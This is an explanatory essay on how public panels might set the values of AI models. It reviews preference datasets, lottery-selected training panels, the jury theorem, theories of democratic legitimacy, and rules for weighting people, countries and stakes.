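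People can name a value that the options leave out if the organiser lets them write as well as choose. Participants in Anthropic's study could propose principles, and those in OpenAI's could add criteria. OpenAI had also asked for answers that reflected different opinions, so its options were less likely to leave out a value.

### Making the options differ

Zhang and colleagues recommend *negatively correlated sampling*, in which each answer makes others of the same kind less likely. They ask a model to write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Adding randomness is not a reliable alternative, because it can change a model's wording without changing the values it expresses.

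Having the model write the four answers together, instead of separately, increased the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. If a model has a 4% chance of writing a traditional answer each time, four separate attempts will include at least one about 15% of the time. Reaching 60% would take more than 20 attempts, which is more answers than people would want to rank. When the model writes the four together, it can take the first three into account before it writes the last.

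The researchers also tested whether the change affects what a model learns. They prepared three sets of answers to prompts from PRISM: four separate answers from one Llama model, the original answers from 21 models, and differing answers from one Llama model. GPT-4o then simulated a rater who always favors one value, for example by choosing the more traditional answer. The researchers trained models on these choices and compared them with the untrained versions.

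With the first two sets of options, the trained models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the untrained ones only about half the time, suggesting they had learned almost nothing. With the differing options, most training methods raised this to between 70% and 90%. A single model required to vary its answers was more useful than 21 models without that requirement.

This is strong evidence that the options limit what a model can learn. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, which suits the narrower question of whether the options make a difference but doesn't show whether people would like the resulting models.

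With this method, the values included also depend on the model. Even with the instruction, 40% of the sets had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival answer. A model might write a caricature of a view that is rare in its training data, and people who hold that view might reject the answer for that reason. An organiser could reduce this risk by asking members of the relevant communities to write some of the answers.

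### Meta's larger dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the new method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of preferences. Its 3,603 participants were different people from the survey's 15,000 but lived in the same five countries. Meta hired them through a data-labelling company and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. For the opening prompt of each conversation, they chose among three deliberately varied answers written by a model and a default answer from Llama.

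| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Conversations per person (median) | 6 | 26 |
| Prompts with at least ten raters | None | 2,582 |
| Participants in samples balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | 473 | 2,215 |

Because at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, researchers can see how far people disagree about the same answers. For 44% of the comparisons, participants also explained their choice. However, the preferences come from only five countries, and only part of the participant pool is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

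### Training on a panel chosen by lot

The earlier developers tried to recruit a suitable panel before asking any questions. In *Democratic Preference Optimization*, Sana and colleagues, who work at Cornell University rather than for a developer, tried to correct a panel after it had answered. They started with 1,394 PRISM raters and set quotas to match American adults on seven traits: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. They then used LEXIMIN, the lottery that raises the lowest chances of selection, to set each rater's chance of a place on a panel of 145, the largest that could meet the quotas.

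The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the *Hard Panel*, they drew one group of 145 and trained a model only on those people's preferences. For the *Soft Panel*, they used everyone's preferences but weighted each rater by their chance of being selected. In the earlier example of eight volunteers for a panel of two, each older non-graduate had a 40% chance and everyone else had 20%, so a Soft Panel would give each older non-graduate twice the weight of anyone else.

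During training, a model gets a *loss* for each rater, a number that is higher when the model fits the rater's preferences less well. The Hard Panel method averages the losses of the people on the panel. Averaged over many lotteries, this gives:

expected panel loss = (1/*k*) × Σ *π*ᵢ*L*ᵢ

Here *k* is the number of places on the panel, *π*ᵢ is rater *i*'s chance of selection and *L*ᵢ is rater *i*'s average loss. The right-hand side is the loss that the Soft Panel uses. Someone with twice the chance of selection would appear on twice as many panels, so the Soft Panel gives them twice the weight.

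### The results, and a possible confusion

For the test, Sana and colleagues used the 75-clause constitution from Anthropic's study. GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, wrote 40 questions about each clause. It then ranked the answers from five versions of a small Llama model by how well each answer fitted the clause. A version got four points for first place and none for last.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average passes through the data | Average points |
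|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | about 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | None | None | None | 1.49 |

The Hard Panel's model won 61.8% of direct comparisons with the model trained on all raters, and the Soft Panel's won 52.0%. The five ranked in the same order for two smaller Llama models, and the Soft Panel's advantage grew with model size.

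Sana and colleagues conclude that representative panels produce models that better reflect the public's values. This may be true, but both methods should give every group the same influence on average, so representativeness alone doesn't readily explain why one did so much better. The researchers drew only one Hard Panel, and another draw might have done worse.

All four models trained for the same number of steps, so those with smaller datasets also went through their data many more times. The models' ranking follows the number of passes. The researchers repeated the test with fewer steps for the two smallest datasets, so that training changed all four models by about the same amount. The ranking stayed the same and the gaps narrowed slightly. But by a rough calculation, the Hard Panel's model still went through its data about 12 times and the Soft Panel's only twice. Training a model on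 ratings from 145 people chosen without quotas would show how much of the gain came from the quotas.

The Soft Panel's comparison with the unweighted model is cleaner, because both used the same ratings and the same number of passes. The gain was only two points above an even split, and demographic balance may not explain all of it, because the Soft Panel also kept people who had rated more answers from counting for more.

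### An American panel that mostly isn't in America

In every category with a quota, the Hard Panel's share of members was within 4.4 percentage points of the share among American adults. But only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States. Another 27 took part from the United Kingdom, and most of the rest were from other countries. Sana and colleagues accepted this because PRISM had too few Americans to fill the quotas.

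In effect, they assumed that a married Christian graduate in another country can represent one in the United States. The universalism survey gives a reason to doubt this, because in some countries educated city dwellers favoured their own group less than their compatriots did, and in others they favoured it more.

The test is American as well, because about 1,000 Americans wrote its principles. A high score shows that GPT-5.2 judged a model's answers to fit those principles. GPT-5.2 ranked each set of answers five times and was fairly consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes each time. A panel matched to India would need a test that Indians had helped to write, and preferably people from India to judge the answers.

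## What gives a panel's moral judgment authority?

A panel's judgment has authority if people who disagree with it still have a reason to go along with it. There are four plausible reasons: the panel is likely to be right, its procedure is fair, the people affected have consented to the result or can at least object to it, or the result only informs a decision that somebody else has to answer for. These reasons call for different samples, so a panel that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

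### Why a majority might be right

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the Marquis de Condorcet's *jury theorem* of 1785. It concerns questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every judge is more likely than not to be right, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one judge. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100%.

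If three judges are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For an odd number of judges *n*, each with a chance *p* of being right, the majority's chance is:

Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

Here *k* is the number of judges who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *n*.

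| Judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The last column shows the danger. When people are slightly worse than a coin toss, a larger panel is more reliably wrong.

The case for a lay panel is strongest when a question depends on experience that no single person has. When a doctor hides a fatal diagnosis, for example, the patient, the son who kept the secret and the nurse who watched them each know different things about the consequences.

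A panel chosen on this ground needs people who are likely to be right and unlikely to make the same mistakes, whether or not they resemble the population. If eleven independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 99% of the time, slightly better than the 101 judges at 60%. So if experts are better moral judges than other people, the theorem is an argument for asking experts.

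Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, expect policymakers to be better informed and more competent moral judges than the public. But they point out that philosophers' intuitions may reflect their unusual lives and, like other people's, change with the wording of a case. Experts with the same training may also share blind spots.

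### Shared mistakes

Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because everyone on a panel usually answers the same questions in the same words. Suppose one question in five has misleading wording. Each judge has a 30% chance of being right on those questions and a 67.5% chance on the rest, which still averages 60%. A panel of 101 will get almost all the clear questions right and almost all the misleading ones wrong. Its majority will be right about 80% of the time, instead of the 98% it would reach if the judges' errors were independent, and adding more judges won't improve that.

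A shared upbringing has the same effect. Savulescu and colleagues note that most people, and in some cases nearly everyone, once accepted that women should be subordinate and that "white" people were superior. If 90% of a society's members learned the same error, a panel drawn from that society will almost certainly repeat it. Adding members from other societies helps only if they didn't learn that error too.

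Discussion can make each member more likely to be right, but it also spreads mistakes between members. An organiser who relies on the jury theorem should therefore recruit from very different backgrounds, vary the wording of questions and record private answers before anyone speaks.

### Is there a right answer?

The theorem also assumes that one answer is correct. Some philosophers, such as Derek Parfit, believe there are objective facts about what is good or bad, while others, such as J. L. Mackie, deny this. If Mackie is right, "right 60% of the time" has no meaning for a purely moral question. And if the right answer differs between societies, a global vote combines answers to different questions.

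A defender could choose a more modest standard, such as what people would conclude if they were well informed and consistent. But nobody can check how often a panel member meets that standard either. Some people may not have a settled view to measure. In their exchange with Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues acknowledge that different survey methods may draw out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences". The theorem is a good reason to want varied and independent judges, but nobody can use it to work out how likely a particular moral verdict is to be true.

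### A fair procedure, and the people outside it

Fairness can give people a reason to accept a result even if there is no right answer. Someone who loses a fair vote, for example, still had as much influence as everyone else. Most people cannot sit on a panel, so an equal chance of selection has to replace an equal vote. This requires a probability sample from a sampling frame that includes everyone, with roughly equal chances of selection. Weighting a volunteer sample can improve an estimate, but it does not give people who were offline a chance of being selected.

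In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that even mini-publics chosen by a perfect lottery should not have the power to make decisions, because this would make the political system as a whole less legitimate. Supporters of deliberation believe that citizens should be able to justify laws to one another. The members of a mini-public hear the arguments and may change their minds, but everyone else would have to obey its conclusions without having been persuaded.

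Lafont calls this *blind deference*, and writes in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy* that theories which require it fail to defend the ideal of self-government. She also rejects the idea that members represent other citizens simply by being ordinary citizens themselves, which she compares in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* to the populist idea that a leader embodies the people. The comparison also applies to any organiser who presents the views of 100 people as the views of humanity.

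Defenders of mini-publics reply, among other things, that deference need not be blind. Citizens can check who took part, who paid, what evidence the members saw and which arguments persuaded them, much as a patient can ask a doctor for reasons or get a second opinion. This is a good reply when the organiser publishes that information and people have time to use it.

Some defenders also reply that the gap between a panel's informed view and the public's uninformed one makes the panel useful, because most people are too busy to study most issues. This is a reason for officials to listen to a panel, but a weaker reason for others to obey one. Another reply is that assemblies with real power could draw more people into public debate, since decisions that matter are harder to ignore.

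In *Scaling up*, Germann et al. (2022) found that people thought a process was fairer, and were more willing to accept a decision they disliked, if a mini-public had taken part. But this was largely true only when the authorities followed the mini-public's recommendations. Perceived legitimacy also rose considerably if citizens made the final decision in a referendum instead of leaving it to parliament. These results concern what people regard as legitimate, which can differ from what is legitimate. They do suggest that a government gains little by consulting a panel and then ignoring it.

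Lafont's objection applies much less to panels that only advise, and she supports several uses of them. In passages from her book included in *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024), she describes how a minority could use a panel's considered opinion to challenge an entrenched majority. A panel can also bring marginalised voices into a debate and prompt people to reconsider popular but unjust views. The Irish process on abortion largely avoided blind deference, because every voter could reject the assembly's recommendation.

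### Consent and objection

A person who has freely agreed to a rule has little reason to complain when somebody applies it to her, so consent is a very strong ground for authority. But if 1,000 panel members accept a rule, they have consented only for themselves. Everyone else would need a vote or a choice of their own, such as a setting that lets each user decide how a chatbot treats political topics. Even that setting would not cover people who are affected by the chatbot but don't use it.

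Sampling is more useful for finding objections. If 1% of people have a serious objection to a rule, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That person needs an opportunity to explain the objection, and people outside the sample need a way to raise theirs.

An organiser who cannot get actual consent can look for principles that people with different values could accept. Gabriel (2020) takes this approach in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, arguing that the aim should not be to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if someone found that theory, evidence and argument would probably not persuade everyone else, and the builders would be imposing their values on reasonable people who still disagreed.

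Gabriel proposes three ways to find fair principles, mostly adapted from political philosophy. One is John Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. For example, some support human rights because they believe life is sacred, and others because rights protect people's welfare. Gabriel cites defences of human rights from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

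Rawls also proposed the *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and might want humans to keep some control over it. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, and might even insist that it benefit the worst-off most.

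The remaining approach is to combine people's views through voting and public discussion. Gabriel thinks this can add the active endorsement that the thought experiment lacks. A principle can be justified without anyone having agreed to live under it, and people's endorsement can make it binding in a way that a good argument alone does not.

A panel split over whether doctors should hide a fatal diagnosis might still agree that doctors should ask patients in advance how much they want to know and who should be told. One member might support this rule because patients should control their own care, and another because it lets a patient leave the burden to her family. Some families would still object that the question frightens people. An organiser would have to put the rule to the panel to find out whether members agree on it.

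A rule can have high overall approval even if one moral tradition rejects it. Anthropic's study therefore scored each statement by its support in both groups of voters. A panel needs enough members from each moral tradition to show whether any of them rejects the rule.

Broad agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found growing agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial differences over what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were under-represented. Gabriel concludes that talk of a global consensus may be premature.

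He faces a similar problem with human rights. Rights against violence and interference have wide support but leave many questions open, while rights to goods and services give designers more guidance but have less support. He also warns against tying AI too closely to today's morality, since earlier generations accepted serious injustices. Even a real consensus should therefore stay open to revision.

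### Public opinion as advice

The most modest basis for a panel's authority is that the panel informs a decision for which others are responsible. Members of the Moral Machine team defend their project this way in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist. They deny that policymakers should turn the results directly into rules. But they argue that experts who want to serve the public need some way to learn what it wants, and that experts who overrule the public should be ready for the reaction and able to explain why they did so.

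The team compares its results with a German expert commission's guidelines on automated driving. The public and the commission would both sacrifice animals to save people. Most of the public would spare children at the expense of the elderly, while the commission rejected any discrimination by age. The commission also recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries, but prohibited "offsetting" one victim against another. The team suggests that experts who reach such an impasse could use public preferences as a tiebreaker.

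Using the data to anticipate a reaction is sensible, but using it as a tiebreaker lets public opinion make the decision when experts are evenly divided. It would be hard to justify giving that role to a self-selected sample of people who like online games about cars. The team itself says governments should survey representative samples of their own citizens.

In *The Immoral Machine*, the philosopher John Harris (2019) rejects the whole approach and accuses the team of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about morality, the law and what driverless cars can decide. He says the team wants to discover what the public prefers and then use the claim of popular support to persuade manufacturers and buyers. Savulescu and colleagues quote him calling the work "useless" and expressing outrage that individual preference might determine who lives and who dies. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) conclude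 in the title of their letter to the journal *Nature* that the "'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking".

Part of this criticism targets a view that the team rejects. Its members also write in Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass* that people reporting a preference doesn't make it wise or just policy. But Harris's suspicion has some basis. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, point out that members of the project also built an algorithm from the choices of 1.3 million visitors. The algorithm models society's preferences and combines them to choose an outcome when a dilemma arises. Its developers wrote that it could arguably make "credible decisions" about driverless cars. Building this prototype goes beyond giving information to policymakers, though it is not a proposal to install the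 algorithm in cars.

Savulescu and colleagues take a position between Harris's view and an automatic vote. They agree that some preferences should have no influence, however popular. The Moral Machine did not measure whether people would save their own ethnic group first, but smaller studies suggest that some would. Following the strongest preferences would also produce different rules in different places. People in the Eastern cluster, for instance, cared more about sparing the law-abiding than sparing the young.

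But leaving everything to moral theory doesn't work either, because the theories conflict. A utilitarian would divert the runaway railway wagon to kill one person instead of five, some other philosophers would refuse, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin to give all six the same chance of surviving. A policymaker could pick the theory, or the expert, that suits her existing opinion.

Savulescu and colleagues propose *collective reflective equilibrium in practice*. Policymakers compare public attitudes with people's behaviour and with competing ethical principles, and look for a policy that reconciles them. Under this approach, public attitudes should have much more influence where reasonable people disagree than where ethicists largely agree. So a policymaker could consult the public about age but ignore a preference for one ethnic group. But whoever decides which disagreements are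 reasonable has much of the power that the public appeared to have.

A panel that only gives advice needs an accurate sample of the people the policy will affect, with a known margin of error, and a decision-maker who has to answer to those people. A minister who misuses a survey may lose the next election, but a company's managers answer mainly to its owners.

### When a company keeps the final decision

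In 1969, Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation in planning on a ladder with eight rungs, according to how much power people have in each. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) used the ladder to classify participation methods that people in and around the AI industry had mentioned in interviews.

| Part of the ladder | Arnstein's rungs, from the bottom up | Examples from Groves and colleagues |
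|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | Surveys, requests for comment |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | User testing, crowdsourcing, workshops |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizens' juries, cooperatives, participatory design |

How much power people have depends on more than the method used to consult them. A survey whose results a company has promised to follow gives respondents more power than jurors have in a citizens' jury whose report the company can ignore.

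Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They concluded that public participation at these companies was piecemeal, gave participants no power to make decisions and had little lasting effect. Companies consulted outside experts more often than the public. Staff who wanted to involve the public often had to argue that it would increase revenue. One interviewee remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

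Twelve interviews can't show how common this is, and every interviewee worked in Europe or North America. Many took part because they were already interested in public participation, so they would probably have known about strong examples at their companies. They described few, which suggests there were few to describe, although some interviewees may have kept quiet to protect commercial secrets.

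The interviews also took place before the larger panels of 2023 to 2026. At the time, companies saw little reason to publish their methods, and one interviewee thought that doing so could give away intellectual property. OpenAI has since been much more open about its panel, but it kept control of the prompts and the final decisions, which counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Participants in Anthropic's study had more control over the agenda because they could propose principles, but the researchers set the rule for choosing among them.

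Consultation can improve a product and reveal mistakes that staff would have missed. A company can reasonably say that a panel informed its decision, but not that the public authorised the decision if the company was free to reject whatever the public said.

Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted some form of regulation to encourage participation. Two suggested learning from US medical device approval, which they said requires companies to involve patients. A regulator could also require a company to respond to a panel's objections before releasing a model. This would give people who are not customers some influence over a company they cannot vote out or stop paying.

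### What a reader can check

A panel's authority depends partly on who set its questions. Furey and Hill imagine a driverless car that must hit one of two other cars, only one of which has a passenger wearing a seatbelt. Aiming at the belted passenger might save more lives, but it would punish people for being careful. A panel that never sees such a case may appear to support always saving as many lives as possible. The organiser should therefore publish every question, answer option and briefing, and say whether members could add to them or reject a question as misguided.

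A panel's authority also depends on who may refuse its result. If only the sponsor can, the panel is advising the sponsor. If the people affected can also refuse it, by a vote, an appeal or a choice of their own, they have much more reason to accept a rule that survives. The sponsor should state these powers before the panel meets. Otherwise, it can treat the result as binding or merely advisory depending on whether it likes the answer.

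Finally, the reasons should be public, including those of dissenting members and of a sponsor who overruled the panel. Because OpenAI explained why it refused to allow more tailored political content, someone who disagrees can question how likely large-scale targeting is or propose a narrower rule. They could have done neither if the company had published only the percentage of the panel in favour.

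## Should people, countries or cultures count equally, and can one panel speak for all?

An organiser who publishes every question and every reason can still reverse a panel's verdict by changing the weights. Suppose that three countries have 70%, 25% and 5% of a combined population, and that 80%, 40% and 10% of their people approve of an act. Even if these figures contain no sampling error or bias, overall approval is 66.5% when people count equally and about 43% when countries do.

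| Rule | Weight of the large, middle and small country | Overall approval | Weight of a person in the small country, if one in the large country counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every person counts equally | 70%, 25%, 5% | 66.5% | 1 |
| Countries count by the square root of their population | 54%, 32%, 14% | 57% | 3.7 |
| Every country counts equally | 33% each | 43.3% | 14 |
| Every user of a product counts equally | 20%, 30%, 50% | 33% | 35 |

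The last row assumes that half of the product's users live in the small country and that users think like their compatriots.

The organiser can use statistics to apply each rule and to estimate how much it reduces precision, but not to decide which rule is right. The choice matters most when countries disagree, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest country's figure and the highest. If most people in each of the three countries approved of the act, no set of weights could produce a majority against it.

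### Equal persons

The usual argument for counting everyone equally is that nobody is anyone else's superior. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny: "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say." But the article argues that unequal votes can be compatible with equal standing when some people have more at stake than others.

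The main objection is that some minorities always lose. Once 72% of people in the large country agree, they outnumber everyone else in the three countries combined, so the organiser could announce the majority's verdict without asking anyone in the other two. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that pure majority rule conflicts with political equality because it ignores the power that comes from numbers. The votes of a permanent minority count as much as everyone else's, but its members never have enough allies to win.

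### Equal countries

The UN General Assembly gives every member state one vote. The argument for counting countries equally on a panel is that each is a community with its own laws and way of life, and its people can reasonably object if a larger neighbour decides everything for them.

But this is hard to justify to people in large countries. With real populations, one Comorian would count for more than a thousand Indians. The result also depends on where borders are. If the large country in the example broke up into five states, approval would rise from 43% to 64% without anyone changing their mind.

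Equal weight for cultures may be closer to what supporters of this rule want, but there is no agreed list of cultures. The Moral Machine sorts countries into three clusters and puts Japan and Saudi Arabia in the same one. If each cluster had equal weight, splitting that one in two would raise its countries' combined share of the result from a third to a half.

### Penrose's square root

In 1946, Lionel Penrose proposed a rule for the UN General Assembly that gives larger countries more votes, but not in proportion to their population. According to Machover's *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* (2007), he hoped that the UN would become a kind of world government. Each country would vote as a bloc, and Penrose wanted every citizen in the world to have the same chance of changing the outcome.

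Suppose that everyone in a country votes yes or no by tossing a coin. In a country with *n* voters, the chance that one person's vote settles the national result is about √(2/(π*n*)). That is one in 1,250 with a million voters and one in 12,500 with 100 million. The larger country has 100 times as many voters, but each has a tenth of the influence at home. If a delegate's power in the assembly is proportional to the delegate's weight, the larger country therefore needs ten times the weight for voters in both countries to have equal influence.

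The weak point of the square-root rule is its assumption that people vote like independent coin tosses. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this model on American and European elections and found that it overestimates how often large electorates come close to a tie. A voter's chance of being decisive was roughly proportional to 1/*n*, not 1/√*n*. On that evidence, weights in proportion to population are basically fair, and square-root weights are unfair to people in large countries. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, show theoretically that square-root weights are right if people's preferences are independent, but that proportional weights quickly become fairer if opinion divides along national lines.

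The argument also doesn't apply to most panels, because members answer as individuals rather than through a delegate who casts a bloc vote. In a simple average, equal weights already give everyone equal influence. Even for delegates, the rule fails if there are very few countries. In the example, the large country would have 54% of the votes and decide every simple-majority vote by itself. Machover says the method works with about 15 countries or more.

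Square-root weights can still serve as a compromise between counting people equally and counting countries equally. The EU has traditionally given small states more votes per person, and Sweden proposed weights close to the square root in 2000. Neither that plan nor Poland's push for the full square-root rule in 2007 won much support. If the aim is only to compromise, there is no special reason to choose the square root over, say, a cube root, which would put approval in the three countries at 53% instead of 57%.

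Another compromise is to require two majorities. *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* quotes a 1952 remark by Penrose about holding two votes on every decision, one counting people and the other counting countries. The act in the example would pass the first vote but fail the second by two countries to one. Requiring both majorities protects large populations and small states, but it favours whatever rule is already in force, which may be unjust.

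### Counting people by what they have at stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." They use "stakes" to mean how much a decision affects a person's chances of flourishing, so strong feelings alone don't justify extra votes. They think equal votes are right for general elections because everyone has roughly equal stakes. They think equal votes are disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because people with little to lose can impose a great loss on a few.

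If people in the small country had ten times as much at stake as everyone else, approval in the example would fall from 66.5% to 49%.

Angell and Huseby (2020) illustrate the same idea in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* with three people and three proposals. Each person badly wants a different proposal and mildly opposes the other two. With equal votes, all three proposals lose by two to one. If a vote counts in proportion to how much the proposal affects the voter, all three pass, and everyone gets what matters most to them.

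Stake weights can also prevent the voting cycles in Condorcet's paradox. Suppose each person's vote between two options has a weight equal to the difference the choice makes to that person's well-being. The winning margin then equals the difference in total well-being between the options. If A has a higher total than B, and B has a higher total than C, then C cannot beat A. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a version that gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off.

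One worry is that the rich would get more votes because they own more. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money isn't always a large stake. A few poor people who would lose a place their way of life depends on may have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment there. But they concede that some rich people would have more influence overall than some poor people. A rival scheme by the political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca avoids this by giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them.

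Measuring the stakes is a bigger problem for a moral-judgment panel, because people often disagree about who has how much at stake. If a doctor hides a fatal diagnosis, some people think only the patient's interests matter, while others think the family has almost as much at stake. An organiser has to side with one group before calculating the weights.

Weighting by users avoids that judgment but measures only users' opinions. This suits a company that wants to know whether its customers approve of a feature. However, it gives no weight to non-users whom the product affects, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, or to people who cannot afford the product.

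### More questions for people whom a model misjudges

A developer can also give more attention to some people without giving their opinions more weight. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer that uses a language model to predict which of two answers each person would prefer. The developer can check only a fifth of the predictions by asking the person, so it has to decide whom to ask.

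Their method ranks each possible question by roughly this product:

expected reduction in error × the person's priority × (accuracy for that person so far + 0.5)^(*ρ* − 1)

Accuracy here runs from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 1, the last term is always 1, so how well the model already predicts each person makes no difference. If *ρ* is −5, the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone the model predicts with an accuracy of 0.7 as for someone it predicts with an accuracy of 0.9. The developer can separately give a chosen group higher priority.

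These two aims can conflict. With *ρ* at 1, doubling the priority of a chosen tenth of the population directed more than a third of the questions to them. Accuracy rose by nine or ten points for that group but fell for the population as a whole and for the tenth whom the model predicted worst. With *ρ* at −5, the chosen group gained about four points compared with equal treatment, and the population's average fell by no more than 0.2 points. In most datasets, accuracy still fell slightly for the people whom the model predicted worst.

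The priorities affected the training data much more than the trained models. When Ding and colleagues compared four settings in two datasets, each measure of the models' accuracy for people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points. Choosing the questions well mattered more. With a fifth of the true answers, the models achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement they gained from all of them.

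This was all a simulation. The people behind the trained models were invented profiles, and the researchers picked the priority group at random and revealed stored answers instead of questioning a live panel. Someone whose answers a model predicts badly may also be rich and eccentric rather than marginalised. The proposal is still useful because it separates how accurately a developer knows people's views from how much those views count, though somebody has to choose the priority group.

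### Who may vote on who may vote?

Letting people vote on the weights may not settle which to use, because each rule can win the vote held under it. Suppose that people in the three countries choose between weighting persons equally and weighting countries equally, and that everyone backs the rule that gives their own country more weight. Equal weight for persons wins with 70% of the vote if the organiser counts persons, but equal weight for countries wins by two to one if she counts countries.

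Political theorists call the general difficulty the *boundary problem*. Before a group can vote, somebody has to decide who belongs to it. If that decision also needs a vote, somebody has to decide who votes on that, and so on without end. Goodin (2007) called it "the problem of constituting the demos", where the demos is the people entitled to decide.

In *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* (2021), Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson argue that democracy does not require this endless series of votes. They imagine a monarch who, just before giving up power, guarantees everyone a fair and equal chance to argue their case. If the people then discuss a matter and decide it unanimously, their decision is democratic even though nobody voted for the guarantee. By the same reasoning, a panel isn't illegitimate merely because no earlier panel chose its members.

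The argument stops the regress, but an organiser still needs a good reason for including some people and not others. Goodin would include everyone whose interests the decision affects, which could mean everyone in the world. Theuns (2021), in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, objects that such standards make the problem worse, because someone has to decide who counts as affected and the answer changes with every decision. Theuns also rejects a single worldwide demos, arguing that citizens could not hold a global democracy to account.

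These objections are more serious for a state than for a panel. A state has to enforce one set of laws on a stable population, whereas a panel's organiser can use the same answers to report results for several populations. She could name the populations before seeing any answers, then publish results for everyone, for each country and for the people most affected. Readers would then know whether the verdict depends on the choice of population.

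### What an average hides

Reporting several averages can still hide disagreement. Suppose half of a population thinks a doctor must never hide a fatal diagnosis and rates hiding it 0 out of 10, while the other half thinks it is the family's right and rates it 10. The average is 5, the same as if everyone were undecided. Nobody holds that middle view, and a rule based on it, such as telling patients half the truth, might offend everybody.

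An even split can also mean either that every country is evenly divided or that half the countries are unanimously in favour and the other half unanimously against. Separate national rules would satisfy everyone in the second case, but in the first they would satisfy no more people than a single rule would.

Pooling can have similar effects in AI training. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) warns that a model may serve some groups less well or less safely if its training gives them too little weight. It proposes scoring each answer by the standards of the group it is meant for, rather than by one standard for everyone.

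An organiser can avoid hiding a split by publishing the full distribution of answers, as CoVal's full version does with its conflicting criteria. But a chatbot still has to say something to a son who asks whether to hide his mother's diagnosis. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen et al. (2024) distinguish three ways in which a model could reflect disagreement:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It would explain to the son both the case for telling his mother and the case for protecting her.
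- *Steerable pluralism*: the model answers from a particular perspective on request, such as that of the son's religion.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. If the population is evenly split, it would tell half of such sons to hide the diagnosis and the other half to reveal it.

Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting survey results but poor for giving advice, because two families in the same position would get opposite answers by chance. Presenting the range of answers suits advice better, though somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Steering follows the user's values, but the user here is the son, and his mother might have chosen a different perspective.

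Language models are not yet good at reproducing disagreement either, at least in the tests reported in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2026). Russo, Nozza and colleagues collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, with people's judgments of who was in the wrong, and asked ten models to judge each case repeatedly. The models matched people well where people agreed. Where people were almost evenly split, the share of GPT models' answers that found the act acceptable differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points, because the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

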